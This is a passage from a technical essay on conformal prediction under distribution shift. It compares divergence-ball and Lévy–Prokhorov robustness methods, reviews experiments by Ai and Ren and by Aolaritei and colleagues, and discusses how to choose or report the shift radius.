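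The 2020 theorem requires only a bound on the shift of the scores, so it does not need such a large radius here. The inputs hardly affect the scores in this simulation, because the noise has the same distribution for every input and the inputs influence the scores only through errors in the fitted coefficients. With 1,000 cases for fitting, these errors are typically a few hundredths, and even the largest input shift changes the average prediction error by only a few hundredths of the noise's standard deviation. The scores' divergence therefore stays close to 0.01 in all three cases, which requires a level of 0.937.

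However, a user would have to know this about the scores. A user who measures the input shift and assumes a limit on the conditional shift gets a bound on the shift of whole cases, and the data processing inequality gives the same bound for the scores. The simulation is a fair test of this way of choosing the radius, but it exaggerates how conservative the theorem has to be.

Ai and Ren handle the two parts of the shift separately. They train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones, convert its probabilities into likelihood ratios and weight the calibration scores by these ratios. They then take the weighted quantile at a level inflated for ρ, which limits only the conditional shift. In the simulation, coverage was almost exactly 90% when ρ equaled its true value of 0.01, and it stayed reasonably close to 90% as ρ grew.

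The simulated shift suits this method well. It multiplies the probabilities of large and small noise by two constants, which is the worst-case form from the 2020 proof, and it uses 1.86, the worst-case cut-off for a 90% target and ρ = 0.01. A less harmful conditional shift of the same size would have left coverage above 90%.

Coverage can also exceed the target when some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that, without a conditional shift, a threshold covers 99% of outcomes for half of the new inputs and 90.8% for the rest, or 94.9% on average. Over a chi-squared ball of radius 0.05 at each input, worst-case coverage is 96.8% for the first half and 84.3% for the second. The average is 90.6%, slightly above the 90.0% that the formula guarantees, because g is convex.

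The proof applies the data processing inequality at each input and then averages with Jensen's inequality. It assumes that the conditional divergence is at most ρ at almost every input, which would be demanding if a small group of patients had changed a lot. A lemma in the same paper shows that g is jointly convex in the radius and the level, so Jensen's inequality also applies when the radius varies between inputs. It is therefore enough for the conditional divergence to be at most ρ on average over the new inputs.

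When the weighting ratios are estimates, the coverage that Ai and Ren's method guarantees falls by up to ½g′(β) times the average absolute error of the normalized weights. For the Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.01 and a 90% target, g′(β) is about 1.25, so an average error of 0.1 can lower the guarantee by about 6 percentage points. A second version of the method also models how the scores depend on the inputs. Its loss of coverage depends on the product of the errors in this model and in the weights, plus a sampling term, so it can work well if either estimate is good.

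Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. At η = 0.8 the average squared weight is e^(1.28), or 3.6, so by the usual rule of thumb the 1,000 calibration scores are equivalent to about 280 equally weighted ones. This is still plenty for a level of 0.937, whereas the single large ball would need 17,200 scores.

Ai and Ren ran two tests on real data, with an 80% coverage target and values of ρ up to 0.04. In the first, they predicted whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, using New York census data to calibrate prediction sets for South Dakota. In the second, they used a study of people's willingness to share headlines about COVID-19 to predict the answers in its replication. Weighting alone improved on ordinary conformal prediction in both tests but still covered less than 80%, which is evidence that a correction for conditional shift is necessary. The 2020 method again covered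 far more than 80%, while the combined method came close to the target for a wide range of ρ.

### Small moves of every score

A divergence ball can also leave out shifts that do almost no harm. Suppose a delivery company records its errors in whole minutes, and a new app adds a tenth of a minute to every error. No new error equals any old one, so the chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler divergences are infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum. Raising the threshold by a tenth of a minute restores the original coverage.

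Aolaritei and colleagues describe f-divergences as restricted to test distributions that put no mass where the calibration distribution has none, and they identify this as a key limitation. The restriction holds for f-divergences with coercive generators but not for total variation, which is also an f-divergence. Total variation fails in the app example because it counts a score as fully moved, however short the distance.

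An alternative to the f-divergence ball is the Lévy–Prokhorov ball, which gives a threshold equal to the (1−α+ρ) quantile of the old scores plus ε. No lower threshold guarantees coverage, because the ball allows every score to rise by ε and a share ρ to move from just below the threshold to just above it.

When ε = 0, this is the total variation ball, and the level rises by ρ, as the 2020 formula requires. The margin ε is added to the threshold and does not change the level. In the app example, ρ = 0 and ε = 0.1 give the exact correction.

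One reply is that the 2020 theorem requires only the score distribution to stay in the ball. Slight pixel noise can make the divergence between old and new images infinite, because the new images contain values that never occurred before, but the distribution of their scores may still be smooth and barely move. If the old scores follow a standard normal distribution and each rises by 0.1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new score distributions is only 0.005.

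The ball is then usable, but it overcorrects. For a 90% target, the unadjusted threshold is 1.28, and adding 0.1 to reach 1.38 would be enough. The Kullback–Leibler ball of radius 0.005 requires 1.46, so its correction is about 1.7 times as large as necessary. The reply also gives no way to derive the radius from a description of the disturbance, since the bound for whole images is infinite.

Aolaritei and colleagues can make that conversion if the score function is Lipschitz, meaning that a change of size ε in the case changes the score by at most kε for some constant k. They tested this on MNIST and ImageNet by adding uniform noise between −u and u to every pixel and replacing a share p of the test labels with neighboring ones. They compared their threshold with the ordinary one and with the chi-squared threshold of Cauchois and colleagues, using a 90% coverage target and 30 random splits.

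Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as u and p grew, while both robust methods maintained coverage. Their set sizes were similar on ImageNet, but the Lévy–Prokhorov sets were much smaller on MNIST. Aolaritei and colleagues had to tune the chi-squared radius by hand for every combination of u and p, and coverage was very sensitive to it. They give this as a reason to prefer their ball, whose parameters follow from the disturbance.

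That is only partly true of their experiment. They set ρ = p directly, but the estimated Lipschitz constant gave margins that were much too loose, so they used k = 2 because it worked. They used this value for all the settings, which is an advantage over tuning each one separately. But the margin was substantial. The score is the negative logarithm of the label's probability, so at u = 1 the margin of 2 divides the probability a label needs for inclusion by about 7.4.

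The Lévy–Prokhorov ball shares the main weakness of total variation, which is that no finite threshold guarantees coverage once ρ reaches α. In the courier example, ρ has to be close to α if many of the extra large errors moved farther than ε, while the chi-squared ball for the same change still allows a finite threshold. *When Environments Shift* presents the two kinds of ball as alternatives. A Lévy–Prokhorov ball suits sensor noise or a constant offset, and a chi-squared ball suits a change in how often difficult cases occur.

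Real shifts seldom come with such a description. Aolaritei and colleagues also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes, and tested on cameras in new places. They measured coverage for a grid of values, with ε up to 2 and ρ up to 0.02. The pairs that just reached 90% coverage gave sets of about seven classes. They had to use the test labels to find these pairs, and the results cannot show which pair is right, because a prediction set depends only on the threshold and all these pairs give practically the same one. The test data show how high the threshold should have been, but not whether small moves or large ones made it necessary.

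### A radius that nobody observes

Every version of the method requires a radius ρ, an upper bound on the divergence between the calibration and test distributions, which the calibration data do not provide. Long and colleagues include this bound in their problem definition as a "known budget". In practice, it is usually an assumption. Coverage of at least 1−α is guaranteed only if the divergence is at most ρ, and the theorem does not give the probability that this condition holds. A report of 90% coverage is therefore incomplete unless it names the radius and the divergence.

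Ai and Ren suggest estimating an upper bound for ρ from a few labeled cases from the new distribution. Such a sample can more easily show that an assumed radius is too small than that it is large enough. For example, a user might take a threshold meant to keep at least 90% coverage for every distribution in the ball and check it on 20 labeled new cases. If the radius is large enough, five or more misses occur with probability at most 4.3%, so five misses are good evidence that it is too small. But if true coverage has fallen to 80%, the user will still see four or fewer misses 63% of the time.

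A user without labeled cases can avoid choosing a radius by asking how large a shift a given threshold survives. Cauchois and colleagues define this quantity as the largest ρ for which the worst-case quantile is still at most q. They use it to convert a threshold into a radius, but it is useful on its own as a measure of tolerance. If the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, let β = k/(n+1). The guarantee of 1−α coverage then holds for every divergence up to

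h(β, 1−α),

the two-outcome divergence between coverage of 1−α and coverage of β. The table gives the tolerance of four thresholds for 90% coverage with 1,000 calibration scores.

| Threshold | Chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 951st score | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| 976th score | 0.231 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| 991st score | 0.819 | 0.145 | 0.090 |
| 1,000th score | 9.82 | 0.367 | 0.099 |

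These numbers require no assumption about the future, and users can compare them with past shifts. For the shift to the new ImageNet test set, for example, the chi-squared divergence between the scores was at least 0.11. The 951st score tolerates less than half of 0.11, and the 976th tolerates about twice 0.11. The 976th could still be unsafe under such a shift, because 0.11 is only a lower bound on the divergence.

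A tolerance is the size above which some shifts break the coverage target, though most shifts above it may be harmless. The largest input shift in Ai and Ren's simulation exceeds every Kullback–Leibler tolerance in the table, but it hardly changes the scores.

The table also assumes that the user fixes the rank before seeing the scores. Someone who picks a rank after looking at the interval lengths needs a bound that holds for all thresholds at once, such as the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 1,000 independent scores, the observed share of scores below every threshold is within 4.3 percentage points of the true share for 95% of calibration sets. The user can subtract 4.3 points from the observed share before computing the tolerance, but this makes the tolerance much smaller. The 976th score then counts as a level of 0.933 and tolerates a chi-squared divergence of only 0.017.

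A conformal threshold that is not adjusted for shift can tolerate almost no shift at its target coverage, but it can tolerate some at a lower coverage level. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to stop an optimization solver early and proves that its guarantee weakens by at most ρ under any shift of total variation distance ρ. For a single calibration set, the guarantee is lower by a further √(log(2/δ)/(2c)), where c is the number of calibration cases and δ is the share of calibration sets for which the bound may fail. With α = 0.1, ρ = 0.05, c = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the guarantee falls from 90% to 80.7%. The solver does not use ρ, so readers can choose which ρ to consider when they apply the theorem.

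Statisticians have long handled hidden confounding similarly, by asking how strong it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Ai and Ren apply their method to this problem. Suppose a researcher wants to predict how a person would fare under a treatment but has outcomes only from people who received it. The researcher can measure the input shift, which is the difference in recorded characteristics between treated and untreated people, but cannot measure the conditional shift due to unrecorded differences, however much of this data there is.

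If ρ bounds the divergence between treated and untreated people's outcomes under treatment at each input, the shift from treated people to everyone is at most (1−e)ρ, where e is the probability of treatment at that input. This follows because the people with a given input are a mixture of the two groups and the divergence is convex. When half of them are treated, the bound is ρ/2. Ai and Ren use the simpler bound ρ.

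When nothing is known about ρ, one recommendation is to compute the prediction sets for a series of radii, so that the user can weigh robustness against the size of the sets. A researcher can then report the largest ρ at which the interval for a person's outcome still excludes harm. The researcher cannot tell from the calibration scores whether hidden differences could be that large, and has to judge this from what is known about the people and the treatment.
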